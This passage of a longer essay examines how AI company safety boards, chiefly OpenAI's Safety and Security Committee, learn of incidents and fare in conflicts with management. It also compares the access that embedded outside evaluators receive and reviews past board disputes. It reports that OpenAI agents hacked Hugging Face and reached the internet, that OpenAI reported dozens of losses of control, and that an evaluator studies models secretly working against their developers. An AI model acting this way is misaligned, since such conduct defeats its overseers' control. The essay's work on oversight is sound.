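OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved, but the investigation was never meant to establish what the SSC knew. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They say the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)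 puts the start at 7 July. Either way, it left out the sighting in late May and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened.

### A part-time committee

Better briefings would help only if someone had time to question them. The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs. Zico Kolter, the chair, heads a university department, and Adam D'Angelo runs the website Quora. The committee has no known staff of its own. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations, according to Not For Private Gain. In September the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

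Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, came close to answering this criticism when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said that the company did the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation. It makes sense to keep the research in the company, where the models are, but the SSC needs a few people who can read an incident log and recognise when a manager's summary has left something out.

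Suppose a warning about the sticking valve in the invented laboratory has to pass from the technician to a team leader, then to the director, and then to the safety board. If each of the three people passes on 70% of serious warnings, the board hears about only 34% of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Now suppose the board employs an analyst who reads the maintenance log and spots half of the serious problems. If the analyst's catches are unrelated to what the others pass on, the board hears about 67%, nearly twice as many, even though the analyst catches a smaller share than each of the three people passes on.

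Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, will probably ask better questions than most directors could, but adding a director does not replace having an analyst who reads the logs every day.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around late October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include an account of how it had told the SSC about each incident, along with figures for the committee's funding, staff and access to OpenAI's technology. Figures would be much more useful than a general assurance of support, because outsiders could compare them from year to year.

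### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI had trouble keeping safety boards informed well before 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve either company's powerful new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* about the test in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed the model's use and said the board gave its approval later.

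OpenAI's directors had not heard about the Indian test either. Keach Hagey, a journalist who published a biography of Sam Altman in 2025, reported that one director found out from an employee in a corridor while leaving a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

Hagey also wrote that Altman told OpenAI's directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. Toner later said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes several times, which was among the complaints behind his removal in November 2023. This account comes largely from people who had fallen out with Altman, and he may have been honestly mistaken about which reviews were complete.

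The Indian test suggests that power alone doesn't keep a board informed, since the joint board had an approval right. A company can fail to ask for approval, and the board may not notice. One remedy is to build the approval into the release software, so that a model can't reach any user until a board member has signed off on it. Toner's simpler remedy was to ask to see the document, which works only if the document exists and somebody has to hand it over.

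### Three dismissals

A board can also learn directly from employees, if they feel safe enough to talk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were the three, and they had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

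Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

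Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and that the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

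OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Their statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, did not specify what the three had shared. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

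Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same information again or being unfair to the people involved. Or the researchers may have only been doing their jobs. But the effect on other employees depends less on who is right than on whether they can tell what is allowed. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak losing his job may decide to avoid such conversations altogether.

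The researchers addressed their letter to the SSC, among other bodies. The committee is well placed to settle part of this dispute, because it could read the investigation file without making it public and say whether the evidence supports the company's explanation. Employees would also benefit from knowing that they can go to the committee before they lose their jobs, without asking a manager first.

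### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a company with access to its internal systems. Altman promised them in September 2026, soon after Anthropic did, and said they would have "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face incident. It said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

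Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of the tests OpenAI runs on models after training. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they learn, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

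The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally states that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so.

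OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold material for technical or security reasons, or to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that on-call staff once let a suspicious test continue. Under these rules, if the engineer isn't on the approved list, the researcher would have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. If the engineer is on the list, the researcher could hear the whole story but couldn't publish it without an attestation or separate proof.

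The attestation rule is defensible, because stories heard over lunch are often wrong and OpenAI should be able to correct them. It also gives the company an awkward choice between confirming an embarrassing fact and letting Apollo announce that the company refused to confirm it. The approved list is harder to defend. The people who most need to talk to an outsider are often those their managers would not have picked, and they are unlikely to speak freely if the company has to know about the conversation first.

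Critics said that all this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quoted Korbak, who called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

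The assessments' narrow subjects may matter more than the lack of access to Slack. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed something closer to this. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and uses Hugging Face as an example. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI admits, in a footnote to its announcement, that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. An assessor who saw only one training run might have missed the 27 June alert, because it came from a different part of the company's work.

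OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. Even some critics thought the four projects were a worthwhile first step. Transluce, for one, hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access.

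OpenAI also has a real reason to guard its secrets, because an assessor who sees how it trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, deliberately or not. In a trial that began on 21 July, OpenAI dealt with this by giving evaluators deep access and limiting what the public could learn. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher for three weeks to test the company's monitoring system. The researchers saw internal code and documents, and OpenAI received their full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had cut from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

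That bargain somewhat supports the argument from candour, since a company may show more to people who will say less in public. But this is an argument against publication, not against an internal check. The SSC's members already have access to OpenAI's confidential information, so fear of leaks to rivals is a poor reason to withhold an assessor's full report from the committee.

### What Anthropic has delivered

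Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay in September 2026, and the company promised them employee-level access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The table compares METR's terms with Apollo's. Its sources are CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

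| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Internal systems | Selected models, data and monitoring records; no Slack | Roughly what the risk assessment teams can use |
| Conversations with staff | Approved employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
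| Material off limits | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Company's power over reports | May ask for confidential information to come out, including evidence | No veto; may require cuts in narrow categories |
| Reply to cuts | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May dispute them publicly without revealing what they hide |

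On these terms Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. METR's subject includes incidents, where the Hugging Face warnings would have turned up. The access has also led to published work. METR's home page lists an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October, and its *Updates* page lists two reviews of the company's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November.

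However, METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

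An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hold back even when no rule requires it to. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR acknowledged that companies could silently leave the exercise at any time, and that it had set a fairly high bar for objecting to cuts. METR also wrote that it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though it stood by its conclusions. This admission is a reason to trust METR's honesty, but a less careful evaluator might give way without mentioning it.

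### Which access would have helped

Automatic notice of incidents is the most valuable term for a board that can halt work. The SSC could not have asked about the message board, because it had no reason to suspect it existed. Notice should depend on events that a junior employee or a monitoring program can detect, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should be offline. A rule covering only "significant safety concerns" would have failed, because the staff on call on 27 June didn't think the concern was significant.

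Under a rule based on events, the committee would have heard in late May, in late June and after the service failed in July. It might still have let the tests resume, but at least some of the people deciding would have seen the earlier warnings.

Such a rule would produce some false alarms, but probably a manageable number. If the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California had all happened in one year, the committee would have received one or two notices a week. A small staff could easily read that many, though it would be a lot for part-time directors.

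The board also needs the right to search incident logs and internal messages without going through managers, in case the notices don't come. Private conversations with staff would help explain what the logs leave out. Publication matters less to a board that can stop a test, but it is almost the only power an assessor like Apollo has. If an assessor can neither publish a warning nor take it to someone with authority, the company can ignore the warning as easily as its executives reportedly ignored the two employees' emails.

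OpenAI could answer the immediate question by publishing the dates on which the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group first heard about each event in the timeline. Settling the wider dispute would take more cases. An assessor with full access to the logs could identify the serious incidents of the past year and check which ones each body had heard about. If the assessor found 20, and the SSC had heard about 12 in time to act, it was learning of roughly 60% of what it needed to know.

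If the Safety Advisory Group had heard about 18 of the 20, advocates of advice would have some evidence that people tell an adviser more. That evidence would not be conclusive, because the group's members work at OpenAI every day and would hear more than outside directors even with the same powers. The assessor would need to privately ask the employees who knew about the other incidents why they hadn't told the SSC. Some might say they feared the committee would stop their work, as advocates of advice would predict. Others might say a manager had told them to keep the matter within the team, as advocates of a check would expect. OpenAI's account of the message board suggests that many would say it had never occurred to them that the committee needed to know.

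## What happens when the body and the company collide?

A safety board rarely survives an open conflict with its company. Of five bodies that fell out with technology companies between 2018 and 2026, four had disappeared or had mostly new members within about a year. In two of the five cases, the company still refrained, at least for a time, from doing what the body had opposed.

A company can go ahead despite the body's objection, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its reactor committee in 1956. It can also dissolve the body or replace its members, and the members can resign. One dispute may involve several of these.

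| Body and mandate | Dispute | Who moved first | What followed | About a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council: advice | Google's choice of members | Employees, with a petition | Dissolution | No new outside council |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers: inspection and publication | Closeness to Google | DeepMind, by transferring the unit | Dissolution | The unit was part of Google |
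| Axon's ethics board: advice, with a promise of consultation | Drones armed with Tasers | The chief executive, with an announcement | Override, resignation, replacement | Plan alive, nothing on sale |
| OpenAI's well-being council: advice | Erotic chats | OpenAI, by announcing the feature | Override, later reversed | No launch date after eight months |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board: power to dismiss the chief executive | Trust in Sam Altman | The board, by dismissing him | Replacement of most directors | Altman was chief executive and a director |

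### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council's eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on ethical questions such as the use of face recognition, but they had no power to stop a product.

Employees objected particularly to Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 of them signed a petition to remove her. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, which had never met. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, attribute the resistance to Google's choice of members.

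Google dissolved the council before it had a chance to disagree with the company about AI, so the case isn't evidence of whether Google would have taken its advice. It does show how easily a company can end a body that exists only by management's decision. Google had picked the members by itself, and when the choice proved unpopular, dropping the whole council was easier than defending James or removing her.

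DeepMind Health's reviewers lasted longer and had a better mandate. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was building an app called Streams to warn hospital doctors about patients with kidney injuries. In 2016 it appointed a panel of public figures to scrutinise this work. The panel could publish an annual report and had a budget for outside experts, part of which paid for a security audit.

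The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, and in July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in doing so. In their first report, published the same month, the reviewers criticised the lack of clarity in the original agreement. In their second, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company.

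Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It said that the panel had suited a British unit but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global effort. The transfer was complete by September 2019 and did not include the panel.

There is no good evidence that DeepMind moved the team to get rid of its critics, and companies reorganise for many reasons. But the reviewers' independence from DeepMind's managers did not help, because their mandate covered a unit that its owner could transfer at will. Their right to publish was more useful, since anyone who had read the June report knew to ask about Google before the announcement. A mandate could be stronger if it still applied when another company or department took over the work.

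### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. Its AI ethics board, formed in 2018, consisted of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. They knew their role was "advisory only", as they put it in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), and Axon had rejected their advice before. But the company had promised to consult them.

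For several years the arrangement worked fairly well. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras after the board advised in 2019 that the technology was not ready. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. Board members described these decisions as evidence of their influence. The face recognition decision is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up a product feature on the advice of a board it could have ignored.

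The drones were harder, partly because the chief executive, Rick Smith, had been attached to the idea for years. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, he imagined a Taser drone stopping a gunman at a daycare centre. The board spent more than a year on a much narrower proposal, a pilot study in which police would use such a drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against the pilot. Since Axon was free to go ahead anyway, the members also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need.

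On 24 May a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith argued that the idea could save lives and belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

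Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the project at about the same time. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had presumably supported a limited trial of the technology but could not accept what Smith did next. In their resignation statement, the members objected to the surveillance in the new plan and to Axon's failure to consult.

Despite the halt, Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity by April 2023, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon had still not sold a Taser drone, and a spokesperson said in September that the work was at an early stage.

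Axon had meanwhile set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The company calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

The nine members won a delay, but when they left, outsiders lost a source of information about Axon's plans. The board had published reports on those plans, and its members thought the reports were useful to legislators and rival companies as well as to Axon. After leaving, the members could still criticise the drones, and did so at length in a January 2023 report, but they no longer saw what the company was considering building next.

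### Why an adviser can usually resign only once

Every adviser can resign, whatever their mandate, even if the company controls their pay, papers and right to speak. Resignation also partly gets around a confidentiality clause, because outsiders can see that a member has left even if the member can't say why.

A company that appoints respected outsiders to a safety board can tell customers, regulators and its own staff that they are watching. It loses that benefit when most of the members resign over one decision, and people who can't judge the decision for themselves then have a reason to distrust it. The protest is believable because the members give something up by leaving.

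Advisers who resign give up their influence over later decisions. An adviser who resigns over drones in June has no say about face recognition in July. The company can appoint a replacement, who is likely to be easier to work with. Suppose three of the five members of the laboratory's safety board want to delay an experiment. If one of the three resigns in protest and the director appoints a supporter of the experiment, the board then has a 3–2 majority for starting it.

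A joint resignation is much stronger than a single one, and threatening to resign is usually more useful than resigning, because it gives the company time to change course and keeps the members on the board. But members who threaten to resign and then stay will find it harder to be believed again, so each has perhaps one serious threat to make. They have to decide whether to use it in the present dispute without knowing whether a worse one will follow.

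A board member can reasonably stay after a defeat, because those who remain can ask for safeguards, as Axon's board did when it expected to lose over the pilot. The reason to stay gets weaker once the company stops consulting the board, since members then have little influence left to preserve. Axon's members had stayed through earlier rejections and left when the company bypassed them.

### OpenAI's well-being council

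In October 2025, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development, to advise on healthy uses of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) made clear that the company would still make the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". In the same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults.

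Reports that the council opposed this plan appear sound, although they rest on unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* described the dispute in a March 2026 article, which Hindustan Times also ran as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. The members had already expressed strong reservations before January, when they met company representatives and learned that OpenAI was going ahead. They unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to get access. One member said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

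Data supported the worry about children. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time, and roughly 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults, though not all would have looked for erotic chats. OpenAI said its system performed much like others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

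In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, saying other products had priority. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributed the decision partly to the advisers. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* mentioned employees' and investors' concerns and trouble training the models, but not the council. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

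The council got the result it wanted about two months after OpenAI told the council it had lost. Its arguments may have reached people the company could less easily ignore, especially once the "suicide coach" remark was in the newspapers. Or the investors and the age-checking errors may have been enough by themselves. The order of events slightly favours the second explanation, because OpenAI heard the council's unanimous objection in January and did not change its plans. If that is right, the case would raise the council's follow rate even though its advice had failed.

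### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Unlike any of these advisers, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the power in 2023 to dismiss the company's chief executive whenever it saw fit. Investors could not vote the directors out, because the directors chose their own successors.

On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest. Fortune (2023) reported that the four directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

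The board lost its support over a weekend. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom it had made interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered jobs to Altman and any staff who left with him, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, a figure from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. He said he deeply regretted it, according to Hetzner and Ivanova's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

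Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. The other three left in exchange for Altman staying off the new board while the law firm WilmerHale investigated. He rejoined the board in March 2024. By November 2024, Sutskever and Murati had both left OpenAI, and in December the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

No court overturned the dismissal, and nobody seriously disputed the board's right to make it. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", according to the summary OpenAI published. The directors gave way because they were about to lose nearly all the company's staff. Like an adviser, the employees could threaten to resign, but their threat was far more effective because they made it together, they had somewhere else to work, and OpenAI could not replace 700 of them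 in a week.

The revolt at OpenAI is evidence that legal authority alone doesn't make a body a real check. The board had the legal power to choose who ran the company, but it couldn't oblige researchers to work for that person or Microsoft to keep supporting the company. The episode doesn't support relying on a company's own grant of power either, because a board that held its authority only by management's permission would have faced the same revolt with less to bargain with.

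The OpenAI dispute does not prove that boards can never overrule AI companies, because it was about a person, Sam Altman. WilmerHale found that the board dismissed him because it had lost trust in him, not over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That finding deserves some caution, because the firm reported to directors who had taken over after the crisis, and OpenAI released only a summary. Toner's complaint about safety reviews also suggests that safety played some part.

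Dismissing a popular chief executive also threatens employees much more than delaying a model does. Many of OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Delaying a model by a month would have left the sale, their jobs and their colleagues in place. The two delays that the Safety and Security Committee requested caused no publicly known revolt.

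Employees do not always side with management. Google's staff brought down a council that their managers had chosen, and OpenAI's staff helped to stop the erotic chatbot. If staff trust a safety board, their freedom to leave may strengthen its position.

### Did the board lack power or an explanation?

Some people who followed the crisis closely think the directors had enough power but used it badly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the dismissal would have worked if they had been open about their reasons from the start instead of refusing to explain themselves. They had a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Employees saw none of it that weekend, only a short statement that left them to guess why Altman had been dismissed.

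Murati's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit supports part of this. She said that Altman had at times been deceptive with her, but that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reports that she did not think the board's process was trustworthy. The person the directors chose to run the company shared some of their complaints but still worked to reverse their decision. The directors could have found out beforehand whether she would support them.

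WilmerHale found that the directors acted quickly, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. Yet Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that it had not seemed feasible until departures changed the board's majority, so the directors may have felt they had to act while they could.

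But preparation was risky. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of the plan. Any investor or executive they consulted might have told him. It is hard for a board to consult widely while preparing in secret.

An explanation might also have failed to stop the revolt because each employee's decision depended partly on what they expected the others to do. An engineer who agreed with the board but expected nearly everyone else to leave had good reason to sign the letter, because a job and shares in an empty company are worth little. To prevent this, the directors needed to persuade a large group of employees in the first day or so, before signing looked inevitable. They would have had a much better chance if they had published the evidence at once and had a successor ready to defend it. It is unclear whether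 that would have been enough to outweigh Microsoft's offer and the share sale.

A board that wants to halt a release can prepare more openly than one that wants to dismiss the chief executive. It can publish its tests and thresholds months ahead, so that a refusal surprises nobody, and it can tell investors that delays will happen. Staff who have already read the tests and thresholds need less persuading when the board applies them.

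### The disagreements nobody hears about

These five cases are a poor sample of disagreements between safety boards and companies, because they are the ones that reached the newspapers. If a board informally persuades a chief executive to drop a dangerous feature, there is no resignation to report and often no document. The company doesn't want to publicize that it nearly released the feature, and the board members stay quiet because they want the chief executive to keep listening to them.

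A few little-publicized successes are on record. Schuett and colleagues mention that DeepMind's internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. OpenAI's two formal delays also stayed private until Kolter testified.

Quiet defeats go unrecorded too, including objections that members drop because they expect to lose.

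Suppose that boards and companies have 200 serious disagreements in a decade and 20 become public. The boards get their way in 5 of those 20, a success rate of 25%. If the companies gave way in all 180 private disputes, the boards' success rate across all 200 would be 92.5%. If the boards gave way in all 180, it would be 2.5%. Researchers can learn how boards lose by studying the public cases, but they can't use those cases to work out how often boards lose overall.

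Companies could narrow that range by recording every serious objection and letting an outside auditor count the results without publishing the details. Axon's board came close to this by reporting publicly on its deliberations. It had just begun a report on the drone pilot when Smith made his announcement.
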